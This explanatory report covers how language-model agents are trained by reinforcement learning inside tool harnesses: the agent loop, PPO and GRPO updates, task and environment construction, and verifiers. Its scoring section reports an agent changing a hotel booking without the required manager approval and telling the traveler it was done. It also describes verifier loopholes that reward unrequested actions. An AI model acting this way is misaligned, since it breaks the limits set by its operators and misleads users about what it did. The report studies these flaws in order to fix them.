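# Reinforcement learning inside agent harnesses: how language models are trained on their own tools, and how this shapes what they can do

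## What an agent harness is, and how a model learns inside one

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, run a program or remember its previous answer, so other software has to do that work. Engineers call this software a harness, and the model and harness together an agent. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair programs, each pair a harness with their maker's models. AI developers now also use harnesses to train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task with the harness's tools, a program scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) to make the behavior in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

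The vocabulary is new. According to the notes in *Fragments* (2026), nobody at the first Thoughtworks retreat on software development, in early 2026, had heard of "harness engineering". By the middle of that year, it was the subject of a whole session at another of these retreats.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function in `stats.py` that crashes when it receives an empty list. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles such a request.

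The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may read and write, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request. The tool definitions give each tool's name, description and arguments. Codex's shell tool, for example, takes a command, a directory and a time limit. The model receives the prompt as tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

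The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run `cat stats.py`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends both the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. With the file's contents in the prompt, the model can request an edit that adds a check for an empty list, and then a run of the project's tests. Suppose one test fails because the new code returns nothing when it should return zero. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, the model corrects the line, and the next run passes. The model then writes a message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

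The user wanted the edited file on the disk, and the score in training usually depends on this final state rather than on the closing message. The prompt grows with every step. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, while every model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens per model call. Codex therefore compacts long histories, replacing them with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation.

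In training, the same loop runs many times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. When a rollout ends, a verifier returns a number called the reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The verifier can be as simple as a program that runs the tests. The recorded sequence of model outputs and tool results is called a trajectory. A rollout can produce several trajectories, because compaction starts a new history partway through.

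### Five parts, and what lies outside them

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divide a harness into five parts. They then wrote two alternatives to the plain version of each part, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses for the same work. Some of their versions show what each part controls:

| Part | What it controls | Plain version | An altered version |
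|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The role and rules the model receives | Direct instructions | The same rules inside a simulated product description |
| Tool interface | The names and arguments of tools | `execute_bash`, `file_editor` | Meaningless names, plus decoy tools that do nothing |
| Observations | How tool results appear to the model | Raw output | Output wrapped in exit codes, process IDs and timings |
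| Context management | How much history the model keeps | The full history | A running summary plus the five latest turns |
| Workflow | The order of work | Free-form | A plan first, then a progress check every three steps |

None of these changes touches the bug in `stats.py`. Song, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym II*, define a task as an instruction together with a starting workspace. The environment is what grows out of that workspace: the files, programs and services that the agent acts on. The harness stands between the environment and the model, and Song and colleagues write its role as a function:

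$$(W_{t+1},\, o_{t+1},\, c_{t+1}) = H(W_t,\, c_t,\, a_t)$$

Here $W_t$ is the state of the workspace at step $t$, $a_t$ is the model's action, $c_t$ is the context the harness maintains, and $o_{t+1}$ is the observation the model receives next. A harness that cuts a long test log to its last fifty lines changes $o$ but not $W$, so the test fails in the same way but the model has less information about the failure. As Song and colleagues put it, the model and harness jointly determine the trajectory. The model learns from that trajectory, so a trained model can lose some of its skill in an unfamiliar harness. This report calls that loss harness dependence.

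The term "harness" has no settled definition. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses it for the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from. It acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) includes the harness in the training environment, along with the tasks and the verifier. Treating harness and environment as separate is useful, however, because an experimenter can then hold the environment fixed and swap the harness to distinguish skill at the task from familiarity with a particular set of tools.

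### Learning from recordings and learning from attempts

The simplest way to train an agent is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect trajectories, often from a more capable system, and train the model to predict each recorded action from everything that came before it. *SWE-Master* (2026), a project on software repair, trained two open Qwen models on about 60,000 such examples before any reinforcement learning.

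This kind of fine-tuning trains the model to copy every step in a recording, including the useless ones. If the recorded agent opened ten irrelevant files before it found `stats.py`, the model learns to open irrelevant files too. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) therefore treats a trajectory's training value as limited by its weakest step, even when the final repair passes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) write in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that agents trained by imitation repeat fixed patterns of tool use and struggle to recover from errors that weren't in the recordings.

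Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts instead, though the arithmetic is similar to fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both methods with one formula, in which each token contributes a step in the direction that makes it more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it depends on the score and can be negative, so the model also learns what to avoid.

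It also matters which version of the model produces the training data. In one *DeepSeekMath* experiment, researchers trained a small model on correct answers to mathematics problems, generated either by the initial model or by the current model as training progressed. The two runs performed similarly at first, but later the current model's answers gave clearly better results, presumably because the model had by then changed substantially from the initial one.

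*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for software agents as often intractable when it starts from a general-purpose model that hasn't first been fine-tuned. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine, and a model without instruction tuning learned more slowly than the tuned version but ended at about the same level. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Reinforcement learning needs at least occasional successes to reinforce, and a model can write a useful search query by chance but is unlikely to produce a working repair across several files that way.

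### The clipped objective and the mask

For training purposes a model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The standard update comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, usually shortened to PPO. In words: make the tokens of better-than-expected attempts more likely and those of worse-than-expected attempts less likely, but give no further credit once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from where it stood during the rollout. With a mask for agents added, the quantity to maximize is

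$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t M_t \,\min\!\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the token's probability under the updated policy, $p_t^{\text{new}}$, with its probability under the policy that produced the rollout, $p_t^{\text{old}}$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better or worse the result was than expected. $M_t$ is the mask, and $N$ is the number of tokens for which it equals 1.

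Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for $\epsilon$. If a token had a probability of 0.50 in a good attempt, raising that probability gains credit only up to 0.60. In a bad attempt, lowering it gains credit only down to 0.40. The minimum makes the rule one-sided, so the full penalty still applies if an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way. Clipping lets the trainer take several steps on the same batch of attempts without ruining the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behavior was 0 and the best result was 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39.

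The mask is needed because an agent's trajectory includes text the model didn't write. In the bug fix, this text is the contents of `stats.py` and two test logs. Without a mask, a successful attempt would train the model to produce test logs. Trainers therefore set $M_t$ to 1 for the model's own tokens and to 0 for tool output. The tool output stays in the context $s_t$, where it can still influence the next action, but the model is not rewarded or penalized for it.

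Jin and colleagues compared results with and without the mask on seven question-answering datasets. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it, although the unmasked version scored slightly higher on two of the seven datasets. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a similar test on another small model showed a smaller gap, with scores of 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it on a scale of 100.

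It is less settled whether to mask tool results during the earlier fine-tuning stage. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to predict tool results as well as actions. These agents at first performed much like agents trained conventionally, on actions alone, but the two groups diverged after reinforcement learning. The researchers traced the difference to the fine-tuning stage, where training on actions alone had made the model worse at predicting its environment than it was before.

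### Eight attempts at one task

The formula leaves open where the advantage comes from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the bug and two succeed. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's value, so a pointless directory listing in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73 as the line that fixed the bug.

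| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight attempts receive the same reward, so each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the task reward in these groups, though some versions of GRPO also penalize drift away from a reference model, and that penalty still affects training. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards.

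Discarding groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail saves computation but biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail about two times out of three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the group is discarded. Most attempts at such tasks, which are just within the model's reach, are therefore wasted.

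Dividing by the standard deviation is also controversial. It gives a lone success among eight attempts an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.875 if only the mean is subtracted. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this biases training towards very easy and very hard questions, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) supports this change, arguing that evenly split groups carry the most information. But *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the bias reflects a consistent weighting of tasks. In large groups, GRPO weights improvement on a task with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which equals 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$, while Dr. GRPO weights all tasks equally. A developer who cares most about rare successes might reasonably prefer the original GRPO, provided the groups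 are large enough to contain some.

### PPO's learned value model

PPO in its usual form trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from any point in an attempt, so it doesn't need a group of attempts to compare. It computes the advantage by comparing what happened with that prediction. In the simplest setting, which Bai and colleagues use, the advantage is the final reward minus the predicted value. If the value model predicted 0.3 at some point in an attempt that then failed, the action there gets an advantage of −0.3, even if every other attempt at the task failed too. The prediction can also change from step to step, so finding the faulty line can get a different advantage from listing a directory.

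But the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn when only the last token receives a score. The two methods also distribute attempts across tasks differently. For each update, Bai and colleagues ran 16 tasks eight times each under GRPO, and 128 tasks once each under PPO.

Neither method is clearly better. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster because PPO's value model needs time to warm up. They also found that GRPO's reward could collapse in long runs, while PPO stayed stable. Both methods reached similar rewards in training.

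### Counting successes

Researchers report the results of such training as pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, or as pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way of estimating it. Draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

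For the bug above, two successes in eight attempts give an estimated pass@1 of 0.25 and an estimated pass@4 of 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes independent attempts and an $n$ that is large relative to $k$. Eight attempts would therefore give only a rough estimate, and Chen and colleagues used 200.

The two measures can differ widely. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, an early model, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. A user without a test suite cannot tell which of a hundred answers is right, so pass@1 better reflects everyday usefulness. Pass@k indicates what the model can do at all. If training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@k unchanged, the model has become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

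### From single answers to whole products

PPO, which Schulman and colleagues tested on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, later became the dominant algorithm for training language models on human preferences. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check came to prominence with mathematics and code. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) used about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 answers to each, without tools and with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. In the terms of the survey by Zhang and colleagues, this is a single-step decision problem, with one prompt, one response and one score. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, then drew wide attention to reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

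Tool use at first developed separately from reinforcement learning. In 2023, methods such as ReAct prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and actions, while others, such as Toolformer, fine-tuned it to learn when to call a tool. Tool use and reinforcement learning came together in 2025. In March, Jin and colleagues let a model issue several searches within one rollout and rewarded it only when its final answer exactly matched the correct one. Their harness was a short loop that looked for a search request, ran it and pasted in the results. By September, Zhang and colleagues had listed commercial systems whose tool use had been shaped by reinforcement learning, including OpenAI's o3 and Deep Research.

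During 2026, researchers turned to the complete harnesses that people use at work. Song and colleagues trained a model through Claude Code and through OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, without changing either harness. In this approach, called black-box training, the trainer records the calls that reach the model but has no access to the harness's inner workings. Rollouts had also grown longer. Bai and colleagues allowed responses of up to 60,000 tokens when training their larger model, almost sixty times the limit in *DeepSeekMath*.

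## Where the training tasks and environments come from

Reinforcement learning for agents needs a large supply of tasks, each with a working environment and a verifier. For its Beam model, the AI company Reflection gathered several million tasks and kept nearly one million, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Some came from open-source projects or vendors, and Reflection generated others.

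### From a merged change to a task

Open-source projects keep a record of every change to their code. On GitHub, the largest host of such projects, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Many pull requests fix a problem described in an earlier post, called an issue, and many add a test for the fix. A merged pull request can therefore supply a problem, a correct solution and a way to check other solutions.

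Suppose the crash in `stats.py` comes from a real project. The developers fixed it by making `mean` return zero for an empty list, and they added a test. To make a task from this fix, a builder first splits the change into a golden patch, which contains the fix, and a test patch, which contains the new test. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by file name, while *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model.

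The builder then restores the project's files to their state just before the fix and installs the software they depend on. All of this goes into a container, an isolated package of files and programs that runs the same way on different machines. The tests run once on the old code with the test patch added, and once more with the golden patch added too:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix | Role in the task |
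|---|---|---|---|
| `mean` of an empty list is 0 | Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass |
| `mean` of 2 and 4 is 3 | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass |
| Sample data downloads correctly | Fails (no network) | Fails (no network) | None |

Fail-to-pass tests check that the agent solved the problem. Without them, an agent that did nothing would succeed. Pass-to-pass tests check that the agent didn't break anything else, so an agent that made `mean` return zero for every list would fail. In training, the agent starts from the old code and usually has to pass both kinds of test to earn the reward.

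The results must also be repeatable, because a test that fails at random makes the reward random. Badertdinov and colleagues run every candidate three times and drop it if any result changes. Builders also have to hide the answer. A copied project normally includes its history, where an agent could look up the later fix, so Reflection removes that part from its containers.

### Rewriting the description

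The original issue is often a poor instruction. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one task whose issue specifies a check of a full commit identifier, while the tests use only its first seven characters. In another, the issue gives the file and the exact text to change, so the agent has almost nothing to work out.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, therefore creates new descriptions from the patches, each with three parts. For `stats.py`, the problem statement, which comes mainly from the golden patch, would explain that `mean` crashes on an empty list. The requirements, mainly from the test patch, would add that it must return zero. The interface constraints, from both patches, would specify the function's name and arguments. The requirements matter because a competent programmer might otherwise raise a clear error, and the test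 would reject that solution.

However, rewritten descriptions are probably tidier than most user requests. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that synthetic tasks can miss the noise and ambiguity of real issue reports. They keep the original issues for their main collection, but only those that three different language models all judge clear enough to act on. An agent that trains only on complete, self-contained descriptions presumably gets little practice at interpreting vague ones.

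### AutoBuilder

Installing an old project's dependencies can take several hours, and *MEnvAgent* (2026) found that ordinary local infrastructure could handle only 10 to 15 builds at a time. KAT-Coder's developers automated this work with AutoBuilder, which runs two agents in a loop:

1. The build agent studies the project and writes a script that installs the dependencies and runs the tests, starting from a clean copy of the code.
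2. The verification agent runs the script in an isolated sandbox and reads the structured report from the project's test framework, which lists individual tests and their results.
3. AutoBuilder accepts the environment only if the framework has collected more than 90% of the expected tests and the results repeat from run to run.
4. Otherwise, the build agent receives the details of the failure and repairs its script.

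The 90% rule requires the framework to find and load more than 90% of a project's tests, whether or not they pass. Checking only that the test command finished without an error is less reliable, because some commands finish without one even when they find no tests. A missing library can also keep a whole file of tests from loading while the rest pass.

AutoBuilder starts each project with a preconfigured base environment, templates for common languages and build systems, and a searchable library of configurations that worked before. With these additions, its success rate rose from 16.5% to 57.2%, and it produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages. The developers also apply the original change's dependency updates in advance, unless those updates are part of the challenge, so that the agent can concentrate on the code.

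*SWE-Universe*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a higher success rate, 75.9% on about a million pull requests, but its building agent only has to write one script that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. The agent may write its own test to do this. A script can meet this standard without running any of the code, by searching the source file for the text of the fix. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85% of its attempts, and in 78% the scripts did so without such shortcuts. During the build, another model inspects each script and rejects any that use them.

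Projects that won't build are left out of the training data, so the data favours software that is easy to install. In the same trial, the Qwen team's own model for building projects succeeded on 85% of Python changes and 58% of C and C++ changes. *SWE-World* (2026) avoids the problem by not using containers. Its models learn to predict what commands and tests would return, which made 16,600 tasks available, though the feedback is then predicted rather than real.

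### The open collections of tasks

Several groups have released their tasks. The first four collections below are common starting points, and the other three appeared in 2026.

| Collection | How the tasks arise | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Pull requests that resolve issues | 2,438 | Python |
| R2E-Gym | Commits (saved changes), with descriptions written by a model | 4,578 in a widely used subset | Python |
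| SWE-smith | Bugs inserted into working code | 50,908 in the Python release | Mainly Python |
| SWE-rebench | Pull requests, processed automatically | About 21,000 | Python |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Pull requests, processed automatically | 32,079, plus over 120,000 without ready-made containers | 20 |
| OpenSWE | Pull requests, processed automatically | 45,320 | Python |
| SETA-Env | Synthetic terminal tasks | 4,567 | Shell commands and scripts |

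The figures for SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym come from *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), which used both for training. The R2E-Gym subset leaves out projects that appear in SWE-bench, the standard benchmark of real GitHub issues, so that models aren't tested on projects they trained on. *ThunderSync* (2026) gives the sizes of SWE-smith and SETA-Env. The SWE-rebench figure is calculated from the Qwen team's statement that its own 807,693 environments are 38 times as many.

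SWE-smith could grow so large because it doesn't need fixes from a project's history. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) explains that a model or a simple program alters working code, and the alteration becomes a task if tests that used to pass now fail. Reflection uses a related method for bigger tasks, in which an agent removes a whole feature and its tests from a working project, and the model being trained has to rebuild the feature.

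A larger collection isn't necessarily better for training. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports slightly worse results with SWE-smith than with SWE-Gym, which is about a twentieth the size. Fu and colleagues, who built OpenSWE, kept only about 9,000 of their 45,320 environments after removing those that were too easy or impossible. Even SWE-Gym needed repair, although experts had validated its tests. The strictest cleaned version in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) has 1,034 tasks.

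Badertdinov and colleagues accepted only projects with permissive licenses, which allow reuse under few conditions. The filters for OpenSWE cover a project's popularity and language, the linked issue and the type of change, but not the project's license. A company that wants to train a commercial model on OpenSWE may therefore have to check the licenses of its roughly 12,800 projects itself.

Terminal tasks ask an agent to complete a job through the command line, such as configuring a server or analyzing a dataset. These tasks have no equivalent of the pull request, so builders either adapt existing software projects or have a model invent tasks. *Tmax* (2026), which released substantially more tasks than earlier projects, found that adapting projects often left too few tasks on some subjects, so it generated its own to control the mix. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a collection of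 490,000 samples, but almost half are existing mathematics and programming problems in a terminal format. Nvidia used the collection to record another model's solutions for fine-tuning.

Quality is the weakness here too. *CLI-Universe* (2026) criticizes both approaches for giving little assurance that each task's verifier works. Reflection examined the open terminal tasks for Beam but used none, because they didn't meet its standard.

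### Synthetic worlds for general tool use

Code histories are little help in training an agent to manage orders, calendars or spreadsheets. Real online services are also hard to use because they require logins, limit the number of requests and can't be reset between attempts. A language model could simulate a service by making up its replies, but *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such simulations can contradict themselves. For example, an order that the agent has just canceled might reappear. Many projects therefore have a language model write the service as a program, which behaves the same way every time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) still defends simulation for services such as search engines, which are impractical to rebuild in code.

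*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds each world in the order a software company might. A model invents a scenario, such as an online shop, and ten tasks its users might want done. It then designs a database that can support those tasks, fills it with sample records, and writes tools that let an agent read and change them. Finally, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. If a component crashes, the model receives the error and tries again, up to five times. The average world has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and running all seven stages a hundred times with GPT-5 cost about $57.

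EnvScaler reverses part of this sequence by creating the data first and then generating a task that fits it, because a task such as cancelling an order requires that order to exist in the data. It also tests each world before use. One agent calls the tools without seeing their code, sometimes making deliberate mistakes such as trying to delete a missing file, and another inspects the code and the results. After 100 such calls, EnvScaler discards any world that behaved correctly less than 85% of the time.

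*ClawGym* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the previous section, in two ways. One method gives a model an invented user, a type of situation and a set of basic operations, and asks it for a request that this user might make. The other combines one of OpenClaw's skills, which are reusable instructions for particular jobs, with up to three others. Of about 30,000 published skills, 16,000 were suitable. Each task comes with the mock files it needs, such as a folder of sales spreadsheets to merge. Code checks the resulting files, and a rubric covers qualities such as clarity.

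KwaiClawEnv, from the KAT-Coder team, has three layers. The service layer converts published skills into running services with documented interfaces and seeded data, and creates additional services for underrepresented subjects. The task layer starts from real business tasks and creates variants by changing details, adding constraints or linking more tools. The evaluation layer filters the recorded attempts and sends information about their quality back to the other two layers. KwaiClawEnv generated millions of candidate tasks and kept more than 100,000, with an average of 15 tool calls per trajectory.

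*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that work from screenshots, so its environments need a working visual interface. It combines 16 desktop programs with 94 imitation web applications built by agents. Outside software can inspect each imitation's state, insert new data and reset it, so the same mail program can start with an empty inbox for one task and a full one for another. One agent prepares the starting state and a correctly finished state, and a second writes the verifier without access to the first one's scripts. If one agent did both jobs, the verifier would tend to check whether the trained model had followed that agent's steps rather than whether it had reached the right result.

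| Project | Environments | Tasks | What the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| KwaiClawEnv | Hundreds of services | Over 100,000 | Services with seeded data |
| CUA-Gym | 110 | 32,112 | Desktop programs and imitation web applications |
| ClawGym | A workspace for each task | 13,500 | Mock files |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 10,000 | Databases, through tools |
| EnvScaler | 191 | About 7,000 | Python programs that hold data |

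The number of environments seems to matter as well as the number of tasks. In CUA-Gym, expanding the pool from 10 environments to 80 brought gains that more attempts in the smaller pool couldn't match. But generated environments can contain errors. The KAT-Coder team found tasks that relied on functions its services didn't have, and Wang, Xu and colleagues tolerated errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage to save money. *Agent-World* (2026) tries to be more realistic by starting from the specifications of real tool servers and filling its databases with information from the web.

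### Shared formats and libraries

A training system has to start an environment, pass the model's actions to it and collect the reward at the end. With a shared format, one training system can do this for tasks from many authors.

Harbor, the format that Reflection requires for terminal tasks, stores each task as a directory. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) describes a similar layout, with an instruction, a file of limits, an environment with its container and data, the tests, and a reference solution. To check a task, Reflection runs the reference solution five times and requires a reward of 1 each time. It also requires a script that does nothing to earn 0 in all five runs.

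OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, runs an environment as a service with three basic operations: `reset` begins an attempt, `step` carries out an action and returns the result, and `state` returns the attempt's current status. Nvidia's NeMo Gym uses separate servers for the model, the agent loop, and the task's tools and verifier. Prime Intellect's verifiers library packages the tasks, the interaction loop and the scoring as Python code, which developers can share through the company's Environments Hub.

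These libraries differ on whether an environment includes the harness. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, it does. A Harbor task leaves the harness out, so the same task can run with several harnesses. There is also no standard unit for counting environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that "environment" can mean one container with one task or a collection with many tasks. OpenSWE's count of 45,320 environments is therefore not comparable with Agent World Model's 1,000.

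A task in a valid format can still be flawed. Reflection first checks that each task is compatible with Harbor, and an agent then judges it on more than 15 other measures of quality, including whether the tests match the instructions.

### The market for environments

AI laboratories also buy environments, often from startups that build copies of popular software such as Salesforce and Excel. The contracts are private, so most of what outsiders know about prices comes from interviews with people in the trade. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave these figures:

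- Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.
- Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.
- A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. For simpler website copies, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported a price of about $20,000.
- Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a sale that lets the vendor supply other laboratories too.

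Automatic construction is much cheaper. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 on OpenSWE's 45,320 environments, or about $20 each. They spent another $576,000 on sampling attempts and selecting the best environments, which brings the total to about $163 for each of the 9,000 they kept. That is still below the vendors' price range, although vendors can supply expert work that no public repository contains. A high price can also be worth paying because a faulty task could waste all the computing spent on it during training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that laboratories spend about $2,400 on this computing per task.

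Total spending is less certain. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed, though not necessarily committed to, spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Even that sum would be small next to the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

The growth of companies that sell training environments shows that demand is real. Halluminate, a nine-person company that makes finance environments, sells to four leading American laboratories and has annualized revenue in the tens of millions of dollars (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, Fortune). Fleet, another startup, reached a valuation of $750 million (Palazzolo, *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*). In July 2026, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from investors including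 insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). The same month, the data company Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

It is unclear whether these companies can keep their customers. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that they have any lasting advantage over competitors. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories were doing substantially more of the work themselves, which avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. Reflection found vendors' tasks good but expensive, and relied on its own pipelines to reach the scale it needed. Companies with popular products, such as the code editor Cursor, can also create tasks from how people use them.

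## How attempts are scored, and what faulty scoring teaches

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that GRPO reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong work. Verifiers check different things, so they let different mistakes into training.

### Checking the final state

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveler who asks a support agent to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveler it was done. A verifier that read only this closing message would have found no violation. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for testing agents, instead checks the records the agent leaves behind.

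The same check can serve as a reward. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts. On a benchmark of 507 tasks, the number it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

Tests for coding tasks work similarly, since they run on the files the agent leaves behind. They accept any route to a correct result, but they cover only what their author thought to check. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) shows how easily tests can miss unrequested changes. One task in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, asks an agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. A correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the tests still passed because they match each request to a coworker but don't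 count the requests.

Six of the 48 AppWorld tasks in the audit accepted a duplicate of this kind. WorkArena consists of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. When its verifier ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in a field that the task didn't mention. Abrich also left out required work and entered wrong values, and none of those errors passed. The edits were based on the verifiers' code, so they don't measure how often agents make such mistakes. But an agent that repeats a payment request because the first response was slow would earn the full reward, and training would not correct it.

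The repair was simple in AppWorld. Each task template got one added check that counts the new records, and these checks rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

### Matching answers and applying rubrics

For questions with a short answer, the verifier can compare the model's answer with a reference. This takes little compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were rewritten but mathematically identical to the reference. On general science questions, where answers can take more forms, rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

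A judge model can assess qualities that code can't, such as whether a report is clear. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge in their evaluations on ClawGym-Bench, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. The judge received the user's request, the final files, a rubric (a list of criteria), and sometimes the transcript. For each criterion it picked a score from a fixed set, and separate code combined the scores. The judge had no tools, so it couldn't test a program by running it.

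Judges tend to be more lenient than rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on mathematics problems in which a judge model had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, while a rule-based checker had rates of 0% and 10.4%. Judges also make similar mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. Nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two.

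Many verifiers combine code with a judge. When a ClawGym-Bench task uses both, the code checks count for 0.7 of the score and the judge's rubric score for 0.3. An attempt that passes every code check and gets half marks from the judge scores 0.85, while one that fails every code check but gets full marks from the judge scores 0.3.

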